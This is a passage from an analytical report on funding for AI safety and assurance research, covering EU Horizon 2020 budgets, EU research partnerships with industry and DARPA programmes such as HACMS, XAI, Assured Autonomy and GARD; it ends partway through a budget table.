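The European Commission's factsheet *The pivotal role of research and innovation in artificial intelligence policy* (2020) put AI investment under Horizon 2020 at €1.5 billion. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, put the Horizon 2020 total at €10 billion in its study of EU research funding from 2007 to 2020, according to The Living Library's summary, *How public money is shaping the future of AI*. The European Research Executive Agency, which manages part of the EU's research funding, reports over €1.7 billion for its own AI projects. The European Research Council's *Frontier research for Artificial Intelligence*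 gives another total, for grants that let researchers pursue their own ideas.

| Basis of the count | Period | Total (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission's AI investment | 2018–2020 | 1.5 |
| All AI funding in Horizon 2020, according to Eticas | 2014–2020 | 10 |
| One executive agency's projects that mention AI | 2014 onwards | 1.7 |
| Research Council projects that develop, use or study AI | 2007–2022 | 2.0 |

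The European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial Intelligence ambition* (2024) makes clear that the factsheet's €1.5 billion, which is given without years, was the Commission's target for 2018 to 2020 alone and not a total for the whole programme. The Commission's plans for 2020 are consistent with that target. They included close to €400 million for AI and robotics in the ICT programme and at least about €120 million elsewhere in Horizon 2020. Three years at that rate would come to just under €1.6 billion.

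The different periods explain only part of the gap with Eticas. Seven years at the Commission's planned rate would come to €3.5 billion, and actual spending was probably lower because the Commission was trying to increase it. Eticas's total of €10 billion is nearly three times as high. A broader definition of AI is the most likely reason for the rest of the gap. Eticas's total was 13.4 per cent of all available funding, which implies that Eticas compared it with about €75 billion, or nearly the whole of Horizon 2020. Eticas may therefore have included a lot of health or transport research that used AI as one tool among several.

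The executive agency's method shows how broad criteria increase such a total. Staff searched the titles, abstracts and keywords of projects for more than fifty AI terms and found over 1,200 projects, some of which only used AI tools. After a narrower search and a manual check of the abstracts, they considered about half potentially very relevant. If those projects were of average size, they received about €0.85 billion. The count also includes projects from Horizon Europe, which followed in 2021. About three-quarters of the projects counted came from a scheme for training researchers.

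The Research Council's page gives its total as "€ 2 010 billion", which must be a misprint for €2,010 million, or €2.01 billion. That averages about €1.9 million for each of the 1,048 projects. Adding the four totals would count some projects twice and mix three research programmes.

### An estimate of the safety share

None of these totals includes a separate figure for safety, so the best available method is to add up named calls. Five calls for 2020, worth €224 million in total, dealt mainly with AI or robotics. They covered robots in four application areas (€86 million), new uses for robots (€20 million), the research networks (€50 million), the AI platform (€20 million) and manufacturing (€48 million).

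| What counts as safety money | Amount (million euros) | Share of the five calls |
|---|---|---|
| One research network at the full €12 million | 12 | 5.4% |
| Equal shares for each theme in the calls that list safety as a theme | 15.3 | 6.8% |
| All calls that mention safety | 204 | 91% |

The first estimate counts all of TAILOR as safety research and nothing else. The second divides the networks' €48 million equally among the four themes, which gives €12 million for the theme that included trusted AI. It also adds a sixth of the €20 million for new uses of robots, because one of that call's six research areas was powerful robots that are safe to work beside. The last estimate is of little use, because it counts all spending on farm robots as safety research on the grounds that the Commission told their designers to consider safety.

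The estimate has a large margin of error. The share would be about 1 per cent if the networks spent only 5 per cent of their money on safety and the other calls spent nothing on it. It would be about 18 per cent if the networks spent half their money on safety, the robotics and manufacturing projects spent a tenth, and the safe-robot area received its one-sixth share. The estimate also covers only one year's planned budgets, so it cannot represent the whole of Horizon 2020.

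The choice of total affects the share as much as it did for Alvey. The €15.3 million is only 2.9 per cent of the roughly €520 million that the Commission planned to spend on AI across Horizon 2020 in 2020. A separate call had €29 million for software research, including better tools for verification and testing. Adding all of that to both the safety money and the total would raise the share of the main calls to 17.5 per cent. That would be too generous, because applicants could also use the money for ordinary software architecture.

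The equal-shares method assigns dependability 10 per cent of the robotics money for 2014 and 2015, compared with 6.8 per cent for AI and robotics in 2020. The two figures cover different subjects and depend on arbitrary divisions, so they do not show that safety research declined. But they also give no reason to think the new language brought a large increase.

The European AI & Society Fund's *How Public Money is Shaping the Future Direction of AI* presents a study the fund commissioned from Eticas, which found that only 30.3 per cent of the Commission's AI-related calls mentioned trustworthiness, privacy or ethics. Eticas thought the Commission treated these as separate areas of study when it should have built them into all its calls. Four of the five main AI and robotics calls for 2020 mentioned ethics or trustworthiness, so such wording had probably become more common by the end of the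 programme. Because the 30.3 per cent is a share of calls and includes mentions of privacy, it does not measure how much of the programme concerned safety. It might also miss a robotics call that asked for dependability without mentioning ethics.

Times Higher Education reported in 2019 that Metzinger wanted the EU to spend an eighth of its AI research budget on the technology's ethical implications. An eighth of the funding for the five calls would have been €28 million, but it would have paid for ethics research rather than work on robustness.

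### What anyone knows about the results

The Commission's 2020 factsheet lists several success stories under the heading of AI projects. The clearest result in verification came from CRYSP-TLS, whose researchers used formal proofs to study cryptographic software. The project helped to improve the protocol behind the padlock symbol in web browsers, and browsers including Chrome and Firefox now use the improved version. But this research was on encryption, so it provides little evidence about whether engineers can verify a neural network.

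Another of the projects, Bots2ReC, developed a robot to remove asbestos from buildings. It could protect construction workers from a deadly material, and a search for "safety" might well find it. But protecting people with a robot is a different task from showing that the robot itself is safe, for instance that it won't drill into a live cable.

Eticas found that EU officials spent considerable time monitoring projects but concentrated on whether researchers had fulfilled their contracts. It also found that the EU did not assess the wider effects of its AI projects. If a project promised a camera system for robots that still works in thick dust, for example, an official could confirm that the researchers delivered the software and a report on time, but finding out whether the system worked on building sites two years later would take another study.

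It also found that universities and research organisations received 73 per cent of the money from 2007 to 2020, and that companies were under-represented. Industry therefore influenced Horizon 2020 less by receiving grants than by helping to set the agenda, as it did for the robotics calls and the research networks. Civil society organisations had no part in designing the programmes.

The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, reached similar conclusions about follow-up in May 2024. Its audit covered the coordination of the EU's AI plans and the AI research funded from 2014 to 2022 (Pingen, *European Court of Auditors' Special Report on EU Efforts*, 2024). The auditors criticised a lack of checks on projects after they had ended and found that the Commission had no "accurate overview" of the AI projects it funded (Science|Business, *EU missed artificial intelligence targets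 due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find*, 2024). They also found that the EU had underspent on AI by €600 million, which they blamed on the late start of Horizon Europe in 2021.

The Commission had expected its €1.5 billion to attract another €2.5 billion through partnerships with industry. According to Eunews, the auditors found that the Commission had increased its own spending on AI research without significantly increasing private co-funding. The auditors also wanted the Commission to do more to ensure that companies used the results. Both complaints are mainly about competitiveness. An agency that acted on them would learn more about which projects led to products, but would still need separate tests to learn which products were robust.

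The auditors recommended a consistent label for AI spending, which would make the money easier to trace, but the Commission rejected the idea, according to EDRi's *The EU spends billions on AI, but can anyone track the money?*. In 2026 Warso and Keseru, in *From frameworks to factories*, found that the EU still had no consistent method. Calculating the safety share from the accounts would also require a second label for safety.

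## Europe's research partnerships with industry

In a European research partnership, an association of companies and researchers advises the European Commission on what to fund, and industry promises to add its own resources. SPARC covered robotics from 2014 to 2020. ARTEMIS (2008–2014) covered embedded systems, which are computers built into other products, and its successor ECSEL covered both embedded systems and chips. The AI, Data and Robotics Partnership began in 2021. ECSEL funded some of Europe's largest verification projects, mainly for cars, trains and aircraft, which companies cannot sell without evidence of safety. Industry money probably increased research on that kind of safety, but it is much less clear that it reduced research on risks that no customer pays to avoid.

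### From a research agenda to a grant

An association such as euRobotics first writes a research agenda. euRobotics (2015) said its job was to develop that agenda and suggest call topics, priorities and a "funding profile", or how to divide the money. The Commission then writes the calls. In a presentation on SPARC, Bourillon said that the private side makes recommendations, while the public side makes the decisions and provides the funding. Groups of companies, universities and institutes apply, and the winners need not belong to the association.

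The partnerships differ in legal form. SPARC was based on a contract between the European Commission and euRobotics. The Commission's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2021) for the AI, Data and Robotics Partnership commits the partners to "all efforts necessary" but is not legally binding. ARTEMIS and ECSEL were joint undertakings, which are separate EU bodies with their own budgets and governing boards. National governments helped pay for their projects.

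Firms mostly contribute in kind. For example, a carmaker might spend €1 million on engineers and test-track time in an ECSEL project, and the EU and the carmaker's government might each refund a quarter. The remaining €500,000 counts as industry's contribution, although the carmaker spent it on its own work and paid nothing into a common fund. As with Alvey's 50 per cent rule, nobody can tell from the accounts whether the firm would have done this work anyway.

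### What industry promised and how anyone checked

| Partnership | EU money (million euros) | Promised by industry (million euros) | Main check on the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | up to 420 | at least as much as all public bodies together | Project costs, through national agencies |
| SPARC | 700 | 2,100 | No common method |
| ECSEL | up to 1,185 | at least 1,657.5 | Cost certificates at the end of each project |
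| AI, Data and Robotics | 1,300 | 1,300 | The association's own reports |

Even the public part of ARTEMIS was hard to audit. ARTEMIS and ENIAC, a sister undertaking for nanoelectronics, had committed €623 million by the time they closed in 2014, and ECSEL took over the payments still owed. According to Science|Business' *European Court of Auditors unable to confirm legality of payments*, the EU's auditors could not verify that these payments followed the rules, because national agencies had approved them and the auditors had no power to inspect those agencies. ECSEL's director, Bert De Colvenaer, replied that national auditors already inspected the agencies and that "usually you don't audit things twice".

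SPARC promised the most industry investment relative to its public funding. euRobotics' *€2.8 billion to strengthen EU lead in robotics* (2014) announced €700 million from the Commission and €2.1 billion from European industry, which would have made the public share 25 per cent. But the promise covered industry's total investment and did not oblige a firm to invest €3 for each €1 it received in grants.

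A group of independent experts reviewed SPARC and eight similar partnerships for the Commission in 2017. Their chairman, Annunziato, reported in *Mid-term review of the contractual Public Private Partnerships (cPPPs) under Horizon 2020* that there was no common, robust method for measuring how much private money the partnerships attracted. The experts therefore could not assess whether industry had kept its financial promises. They marked all nine partnerships as needing improvement on this point.

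ECSEL had stricter rules. Its private members could count only the costs of projects that ECSEL funded, minus any public money they received for those projects. In the bio-based industries partnership, €2.35 billion of the €2.52 billion that firms reported came from activities outside the funded projects. The EU's auditors do not check these outside activities.

The European Court of Auditors' *Annual report on EU joint undertakings for the 2024 financial year* (2025) lists €1,721 million in reported contributions from ECSEL's private members by the end of 2024, which appears to exceed their target. But only €26 million of that was cash, and €974 million (57 per cent) was in-kind spending that had not yet been validated. Cash and validated contributions together came to 45 per cent of the target, more than ten years after ECSEL began. ECSEL's successor can validate in-kind spending only after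 the EU and national governments have made every payment on a project and the final cost certificates have arrived. Officials therefore planned the next partnership without a confirmed figure for the last one, though the delay does not suggest that firms failed to do the work.

If everyone had met their targets, the EU and national governments would have paid about 59 per cent of ECSEL's costs. On average, then, a firm would have joined only if it expected a private gain of at least about 41 per cent of its costs.

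*European Commission and the AI, Data and Robotics Association sign partnership* (2021), published by Adra, the association on the private side, announced equal public and private investments of €1.3 billion each in the AI, Data and Robotics Partnership. Replying to criticism from the auditors, the European Commission (2024) said that most EU-funded AI projects were research or coordination projects for which it paid 100 per cent of the costs. Firms in these projects bear almost none of the costs themselves, so the private €1.3 billion has to come mainly from spending elsewhere.

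The Commission conceded that it could not fully track co-financing through the programmes' funding rates, and planned to use Adra's reports when they became available. It expected about as much private money per public euro as in the two earlier partnerships, SPARC and one on big data. But the experts had been unable to assess private contributions to nine partnerships, including those two.

### "Industrial requirements"

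Five organisations proposed the new partnership in Adra's *AI, Data and Robotics Partnership* (2020), which predates Adra. Two were the existing associations for big data and robotics. The other three, ELLIS, EurAI and CLAIRE, mainly represent AI researchers, so the agenda did not come only from industry.

The proposal listed accuracy, robustness, repeatability and trustworthiness as "critical requirements" and grouped them under the difficulty and cost of deploying AI systems. It treated public mistrust mainly as an obstacle to sales. According to the proposal, unfounded mistrust would slow the uptake of AI, but ignorance of real dangers, such as the limits of self-driving cars, could also damage a market. This is a sensible commercial argument for safety, but it is weaker for harms that would not put buyers off, such as those from a system that works well for its owner and badly for everyone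 else.

The Commission used similar language in its first calls for the partnership. Ideal-ist's *Verifiable robustness, energy efficiency and transparency for Trustworthy AI* reproduces a 2021 topic with a budget of €36 million and the subtitle "Scientific excellence boosting industrial competitiveness". The Commission wanted, among other results, AI systems that would "meet the industrial requirements in terms of autonomy, accuracy, safety, repeatability, robustness", as well as resilience and security. Accuracy, robustness and repeatability had appeared in the proposal. A footnote defined industry to include public and private services, so a hospital's requirements would count too.

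The Commission also wanted levels of performance that were guaranteed or verifiable, with stated confidence levels. That is more exact than the expert group's checklist of 2019. But applicants had to focus on one of five research areas:

- new methods of learning and reasoning, including ones with performance guarantees
- transparency, with verifiable levels of performance
- lower use of data and energy
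- AI that runs on local devices
- AI that can anticipate its effects on large groups of people

A team could therefore win funding under "verifiable robustness" for a model that used less electricity. An equal split would have given €7.2 million to the transparency area, where the demand for verifiable performance was clearest.

The same call included other topics on AI, and the Commission labelled only some of them as part of the partnership.

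| AI topic in the 2021 call | Budget (million euros) | Proposals | Partnership label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, energy efficiency and transparency | 36 | 38 | Yes |
| Coordination, standards and adoption | 13 | 3 | Yes |
| Network of AI research centres | 9 | 2 | No |
| Gender, race and other biases in AI | 10 | 24 | No |
| AI to fight disinformation | 13 | 22 | No |

The €7.2 million is 9 per cent of the €81 million for these topics. This is slightly more than the estimated 5 to 7 per cent for the main AI and robotics calls of 2020, but the methods are too rough for the difference to mean much.

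The link between agenda and calls was looser for SPARC, although the first robotics call drew on euRobotics' agenda. Experts who reviewed the nine partnerships found that call topics were often broad and their requirements "not always well specified", and they wanted clearer links between agendas and calls. If applicants can choose to work on something else, an association achieves little by getting "dependability" into a call.

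### Verification for cars, trains and aircraft

ECSEL's verification projects were much larger than most academic ones. ENABLE-S3 ran from 2016 to 2019 with around 70 partners and a total budget of roughly €65 million, more than five times the EU grant for the TAILOR network. AVL, an Austrian company that sells testing equipment to carmakers, coordinated the project. The partners wanted to test automated systems with at most half the effort that conventional methods required. They worked mainly on transport, but also on farming and healthcare.

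Road tests alone take too long to show that an automated car is as safe as a human driver. If human drivers have one fatal crash every 200 million kilometres, the car's makers would have to drive it about 600 million kilometres without a fatal crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that it is no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 50 kilometres an hour would need nearly 14 years, and a significant change to the software could make the result out of date.

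ENABLE-S3's partners combined simulation with physical tests and looked for ways to select the most useful situations to test. If an automated car needs 21 metres to stop, for example, engineers learn very little from an obstacle 60 metres ahead, because almost any working system would stop in time. They learn much more from obstacles at 20, 22 and 24 metres, especially if they also vary the rain, the light and the delay before the camera detects the obstacle. Ten values for each of five such conditions give 100,000 combinations, so software has to choose which ones to run.

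This makes testing cheaper, but the results depend on the simulator. If its artificial rain doesn't blur the camera image the way real rain does, the car can pass every test and still fail on a wet road. Simulation will also miss any situation that nobody included, such as the one in which the radar lost four aircraft.

AMASS (2016–2019) worked on assurance. Tecnalia, a Spanish research institute, led 29 partners with a budget of about €20 million. They built an open-source platform for assembling and reusing the evidence that regulators and customers require. For example, a company that has shown a brake controller is safe in one train may want to use it in another. The platform can record which parts of the safety argument depend only on the controller and which depend on the train's weight or speed. Engineers then have to redo only the parts that depend on the train, provided that somebody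 has recorded every dependency correctly.

RISE, a Swedish research institute, coordinated VALU3S (2020–2023), which had about 40 partners and a budget of around €25 million. The partners compared ways of testing safety and security together, since an attacker who gets into a braking system can make it unsafe. They published an online catalogue of verification and validation methods, which helps engineers find a suitable method but is not evidence that any particular product has become safer.

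The main intended benefit of the three projects was to reduce the time and money spent on each safety argument. A company could use the savings to test more thoroughly or to release its product sooner. Either would count as a success for the project, but only more thorough testing would make the product safer.

The three projects together cost about €110 million, a little under 3 per cent of the €4.0 billion that the EU, governments and industry were supposed to put into ECSEL. The share spent on verification was at least that large, because many other ECSEL projects tested their own products.

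### Who steered the research?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, thinks that industry had far too much control over Europe's research partnerships. In *The European Commission wants co-decision for industry* (2021), it objected to the Commission's plan for nine new joint undertakings with €9.6 billion of public money, under which industry would again draft the long-term strategies and detailed annual plans and could veto the Commission's proposals. The campaigners added that industrial partners in one earlier undertaking had refused to pay what they had promised towards the running costs of projects. The Commission responded by no longer asking for such payments.

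Corporate Europe Observatory's *New reports* appeared in May 2020, when the consequences of being unprepared for an epidemic were obvious. It argued that two partnerships, in health and bio-based industries, had spent €3.6 billion mostly on projects that were profitable for their members. In its most serious example, minutes of a board meeting indicated that drug companies had opposed a Commission proposal to fund preparation for epidemics, including faster approval of vaccines.

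This is a campaign group's reading of the evidence, and neither partnership was about AI. Veto power is also less of a problem for the AI partnerships. National governments sat on ECSEL's board alongside industry and the Commission, while SPARC and the AI, Data and Robotics Partnership could only recommend topics. An association can shape a programme even without a veto, because busy officials may find it easier to edit an industry agenda than to write their own. Ufuk Avrupa's *Artificial intelligence, data and robotics* presents the newer partnership to potential applicants as a way to "shape directly with the European Commission" the direction of the field.

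The Commission defended Adra in its 2024 reply to the auditors, writing that the association had grown to over 133 members, including universities as well as large companies, and that it invited outside experts to its discussions. The Commission also thought the partnership had helped organise European support for AI research. This reasonably answers the charge that Adra is closed to outsiders, but it does not show whether the members neglect risks that matter little to them.

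The 2017 review partly supports both sides. The experts judged the nine partnerships efficient and open overall. But in the robotics partnership, non-members received only 46 per cent of the EU's money, the lowest share of the nine. Companies received 26 per cent, so at least 28 per cent must have gone to association members that were not companies, presumably universities and research institutes. People who helped write the agenda, or whose colleagues did, were well placed to win the grants, whether or not they worked in industry.

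Later official evaluations have focused on how much extra money partnerships attract. The European Commission's *Performance of European Partnerships* (2024) counts €25 billion of EU funding and €40 billion from partners, which include governments as well as companies. According to ERA-LEARN's *Interim Evaluation of Horizon Europe*, the rest of Horizon Europe attracted only about 9 cents for each public euro. In AI, though, the auditors had found no significant rise in private co-financing. None of these findings shows whether partners chose the research that society most needed.

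Industry wants a larger role in the next EU budget. The employers' federation BusinessEurope asked for a part in "shaping priorities, designing calls, and overseeing implementation" in *Strengthening the HE and ECF combination in the MFF* (2025).

### Did industry money favour some risks over others?

The co-funding condition suggests that industry money would increase research on certifiable product safety and reduce research on risks that no customer pays to reduce. The evidence for the first effect is better than the evidence for the second.

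ENABLE-S3, AMASS and VALU3S focused on products that need certification or similar approval. Their partners paid part of the cost and stood to gain directly, since cheaper evidence for approval would bring a product to market sooner. A testing company such as AVL could also sell the resulting tools. Without such partners, a university department probably could not have assembled 70 organisations and €65 million for the same purpose.

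The choice of products has other explanations, though. Certification standards give researchers a clear target, which makes cars and trains easier to study than the effects of a recommendation algorithm on public debate. Europe also has a lot of carmakers, so a programme run entirely by civil servants might well have funded automated driving too. Fuest, Gros and colleagues (2025) argued in *Funding Ideas, not Companies* that a large share of the EU's research money had gone to a few big corporations with modest records of innovation. ERA Portal Austria (2025), summarising their findings, noted that the EU's five largest corporate spenders on research were all in the car industry.

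The claim that industry money reduced other safety research needs evidence that it displaced some of that research, and the 2021 call provides a small test. The topics on bias and disinformation, where the people harmed are often not the customers, lay outside the partnership, as one would expect if industry had little interest in them. But the Commission still gave them €23 million, about three times the equal-split estimate for verifiable performance. The bias topic drew 24 proposals for its €10 million, compared with 38 for the €36 million on robustness. Unless the bias proposals were much smaller, the bias topic lacked money rather than willing researchers, but nobody has shown that it would have received more without the partnership.

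The comparison between ECSEL and the AI, Data and Robotics Partnership also fits the theory. Firms had to pay about 41 per cent of the cost in ECSEL, and its big safety projects stayed close to products the firms could sell. In the newer partnership, where the Commission usually pays the full cost, the topics include AI's effects on large groups of people. But ECSEL dealt with chips and embedded systems, so its subject could also explain the difference.

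The hypothesis would be weaker if firms had often proposed research on harms to third parties, and paid their share of it, where no law or customer required it. It would also be weaker if EU calls outside the partnerships put as large a share of their safety money into certified products, since the Commission's own preferences would then be the more likely cause. The claim about displacement would look weak if spending on unprofitable risks had held steady or risen in the fields where partnerships grew fastest. To check this, researchers would need to label projects inside and outside the partnerships by type of risk and compare them over time. Drafts of agendas and calls would also help, because they would show which topics industry had removed and which it had never been asked to consider.

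## DARPA's assurance and robustness programmes since 2012

In the 1980s DARPA expected AI to become more dependable as it became more capable. From 2012 it also ran programmes focused mainly on assurance. High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) tried to prove that the software in drones and other vehicles lacked the flaws that hackers exploit. Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) sought ways to make the outputs of machine learning systems explainable. Assured Autonomy sought evidence that vehicles that learn would stay safe, and Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) sought defences against inputs that an enemy has altered to cause a model to make errors.

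HACMS has the most convincing results, although it verified conventional software that did not learn. DARPA budgeted about $144 million for the other three programmes for fiscal years 2018 to 2020, roughly 9 per cent of its AI research money.

### HACMS: proofs tested by attackers

In 2011, researchers took over the software of a car without touching it. One method was to hide code in a song, which ran when the car's CD player read the file. The car's computers were all connected, so a flaw in the music player could give an attacker control of the brakes. Military vehicles had similar weaknesses, and HACMS was meant to test whether formal methods could remove them. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the work from the point of view of people who managed it.

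Proofs had long been too laborious for software of a useful size, but the tools were improving. Many questions about a program can be answered by checking whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a long formula. On one set of these problems, the best solver of 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80, while the best solver of 2011 took 40 seconds on the same computer.

Researchers had also finished seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can access. It has about 10,000 lines of code, and its correctness proof has about 480,000. Writing the code took two person-years, and proving it correct took another eleven. At that rate, proving 80,000 lines of drone software fully correct would take 88 person-years. The HACMS teams therefore proved simpler properties of most of the code and full correctness only for critical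 parts.

One of the simpler properties was memory safety. Suppose a drone reserves 8 bytes of memory for a command and an attacker sends 12. In an unsafe program, the extra 4 bytes can overwrite whatever is stored next, which may let the attacker run their own code. Galois, a software company, designed a programming language that rules out such errors, and the team rewrote much of a hobby quadcopter's software in it. The team also proved that the quadcopter would discard any message that was malformed or came from an unauthorised sender.

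DARPA hired a red team of professional hackers to attack the vehicles before the work began and after each of its three phases. The team had six weeks for each of the first three rounds, and complete access to the source code.

| Round | What the attackers could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | Attack by radio | They took control of the quadcopter in flight |
| Phase 1 | Attack the rebuilt quadcopter by radio | They could not break in |
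| Phase 2 | Also run any code they liked in the part of the computer that handled the camera | They destroyed the camera software but could not affect the flight |
| Phase 3 | Load malware through a disloyal maintenance worker or a tampered camera | The helicopter stayed inside its permitted area |

From the second phase, the tests included Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without pilots. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, Boeing's engineers had been confident that nobody could hack it, but the red team quickly took over the whole system. After the software had been rebuilt, DARPA repeated the attack in flight with two test pilots on board. The attackers failed, and the pilots noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

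The helicopter stayed in its permitted area because of a geofence, a small program that overrides all the others if the vehicle is about to leave that area. Rushby had proposed something similar in 1988, when he separated the minimum a system must achieve from how well it should perform. Engineers can prove that a geofence works without defining what counts as a well-flown mission.

These tests are much stronger evidence than the trouble-free demonstrations of the Fifth Generation project, because skilled people were trying to make the software fail and had succeeded before the changes. But the tests excluded physical attacks, the researchers assumed that the hardware was correct, and an enemy could still jam the radio. One team's failure over six weeks also does not show that a better-funded team would fail.

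A proof also holds only if its assumptions are true. Fisher and colleagues give the example of CompCert, a compiler that translates C code into machine instructions and that its developer had proved correct. John Regehr, a specialist in programming languages, tested it and other compilers with randomly generated programs. The errors he found in CompCert were in a part that the proof did not cover and in its model of the hardware. Six years of computer time revealed no errors in the part that the proof covered, whereas every other compiler he tested had errors in the corresponding part.

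HACMS produced open-source code and tools, which DARPA later applied to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. Fisher says in *Formal Methods at Scale* that the programme's success also led Congress to order the Pentagon to study formal methods. Neither account of the programme gives its total cost.

The most useful part of HACMS for AI may be how it isolated the camera software. Engineers could put a neural network in the same compartment, so that an attacker who corrupted it could not reach the flight controls. However, the network could still mistake a crowd for an empty field, and the flight software, working as designed, would act on that error.

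### XAI: when an explanation helps

In 1983 DARPA expected expert systems to explain their conclusions by displaying the rules they had used, but a neural network has no such list of rules. DARPA's explainable AI programme, XAI, began research in 2017 and ended in 2021. Its manager, Gunning, listed questions users would want answered, including "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?", in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017).

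Highnam (2018), a slide presentation by DARPA's deputy director, gives the example of a system that identifies a Russian tank and adds that "it has a rounded front fender". An analyst could check the fender against the photograph, but not whether the network had used it to identify the tank. If the network had instead relied on snow, because Russian tanks usually stood on snow in its training pictures, the remark would describe the tank correctly but misrepresent how the network made its decision. The analyst would then trust the system more, despite having reason to trust it less.

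Slides by Scherlis, from the DARPA office that ran XAI, list three technical approaches: building models with a structure that people can interpret, training networks to use features that people recognise, and leaving the original model unchanged while fitting a simpler one to its answers. The last approach works with any model, but the simpler model is only an approximation. If it matches the network's answers on 950 of 1,000 images, and the network is wrong on 30, all 30 errors could be among the 50 images on which the two differ, in which case the simpler model would explain none of them.

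DARPA therefore wanted to test explanations on people. At the start, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) set out two kinds of test problem, data analysis and autonomous systems, and made the psychology of explanation part of the research. According to DARPA's budget request to Congress, *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), developers would first test their systems on problems they had chosen themselves, then move in 2020 to problems chosen by the government. This order was sensible because a team that picks its own problems is likely to pick ones that suit its method.

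If such a study only asked users how much they trusted the system, a persuasive but empty explanation could easily score better than a good one. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 cases, and users who see no explanation catch 10 of its 20 mistakes, so that together they get 90 cases right. A good explanation might help users catch 15 mistakes but also make them wrongly reject 2 correct answers, for a total of 93. The empty explanation might make them accept every answer, which would reduce the total to 80.

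In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha wrote that the programme aimed to help users trust AI systems "appropriately", which includes distrusting them when they are wrong. DARPA put more weight on adoption in its budget request, where it said that developers, users and senior leaders needed to feel confident enough to deploy AI.

The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, was still presenting XAI in *XAI* (2022), a year after the research ended. This indicates some interest among the people who evaluate weapons, but it doesn't show that any weapon in service gives useful explanations.

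### Assured Autonomy: evidence that can expire

The Assured Autonomy programme dealt with vehicles that may have to act on their own, when a person has no time to read an explanation. DARPA wrote in its budget request that existing testing and verification methods applied only to systems that did not learn and that worked in well-understood surroundings. It wanted "continual assurance", in which the evidence for safety is rechecked while the system runs.

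For example, a drone might use a neural network to find landing pads. Its assurance case might include the claim that the network finds the pad in at least 99 of 100 daylight approaches. That claim does not apply at dusk. A run-time monitor compares the camera's images with those used in training. If the training images had an average brightness of 120, with a standard deviation of 10, and the camera now records 60, the scene is six standard deviations darker than the training average. The monitor would mark the claim as unsupported, and the drone would climb and return to base by satellite navigation.

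For 2020, DARPA planned monitors that detect when conditions have drifted from the training data, and software that re-evaluates an assurance case as this happens. It also wanted algorithms that enforce safety limits on a learning system, much as the HACMS geofence did for ordinary software.

Monitors make errors too. If one runs ten checks a second and raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of them, it will interrupt the drone 36 times an hour. Engineers could require five alarms in a row before the drone reacts, but that takes half a second, in which a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 10 metres. A monitor can also miss a dangerous change. A white tarpaulin that looks like a landing pad might have normal brightness, so a practical monitor would have to compare much more than brightness. An alarm is useful only if the vehicle can then do something safe, which is easier for a drone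 with a full battery than for one that is about to run out.

The programme was due to test its methods on several vehicles of interest to the military. The budget request describes plans, so it does not show how well the monitors worked. Judging the programme would require knowing how often they missed dangers or raised false alarms on those vehicles.

### GARD: inputs chosen by an enemy

A monitor that looks for unusual images may miss an attack designed to look normal. GARD, which was part of DARPA's basic research, addressed this problem. DARPA wrote in its 2019 budget request that attacks on machine learning had become sophisticated and that defences had not kept up.

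A very simple image classifier shows why these attacks work. Suppose it multiplies the brightness of each pixel, xᵢ, by a weight, wᵢ, and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If s is positive, the classifier reports a truck. To hide a truck, an attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε will darken the pixels with positive weights and brighten those with negative weights. This lowers the score by

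ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

With 10,000 pixels, weights of 0.01 or −0.01, and ε = 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the attacker can change the score by 1. A truck with a score of 0.8 drops to −0.2 and is no longer reported, although no pixel has changed by more than 1 per cent of the scale. If these changes were random, they would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.01. Testing with random noise would therefore make the classifier seem a hundred times more robust than it is against an attacker.

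GARD's researchers were to find the causes of such weaknesses, develop defences and "establish robustness properties", which means showing what an attacker cannot do. In this example, the absolute values of the weights add up to 100, so no attack with ε below 0.008 can hide the truck. The equivalent limit for a neural network is much harder to calculate, because its output is not a simple weighted sum. It would also not cover an enemy who makes larger changes, such as putting a painted sheet over the truck.

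DARPA planned to build a testbed with simulated attacks and open competitions. This would correct a common weakness in such research, where people who invent a defence tend to test it against attacks they already know. HACMS had dealt with the same problem by giving its attackers the source code.

### Successors since 2022

Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), which DARPA announced in 2022, combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning, the rule-based approach of the 1980s. According to MeriTalk's summary of the rationale at the launch, learned systems lack robustness and are hard to interpret, while symbolic systems can be assured but cope badly with real-world uncertainty. Combining them is meant to give the strengths of both, although, as in TAILOR's similar work, the symbolic part would still depend on what the network had detected.

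A newer programme, CLARA, has a similar aim. *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reported that DARPA wants CLARA's participants to produce open-source software and that the difficulty of verifying machine learning was slowing its adoption in critical military uses. DARPA (2026) extended the proposal deadline to 17 April and planned to start work on 22 June 2026.

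The title of DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a call for proposals issued on 12 March 2025, again implies an enemy. A 2026 call from another office moves further from traditional engineering. In it, DARPA seeks assured and understandable AI for soldiers and also wants to reduce "risks of misalignment of machine actions and human interests", wording used by researchers who worry about what advanced AI systems will try to do. DARPA lists this aim beside energy efficiency in the same research area.

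### What share of DARPA's AI money?

The assurance programmes grew while DARPA was increasing its AI spending overall. In 2018 it launched AI Next, a campaign on which it planned to spend $2 billion over five years. The best years for estimating the assurance programmes' share of DARPA's AI spending are 2018 to 2020, because the 2019 budget request gives figures for XAI, Assured Autonomy and GARD, and an independent estimate of DARPA's AI spending covers the same period.

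| Programme (millions of dollars) | Fiscal 2018 | Fiscal 2019 | Fiscal 2020 (requested) | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XAI | 17.45 | 18.83 | 26.05 | 62.33 |
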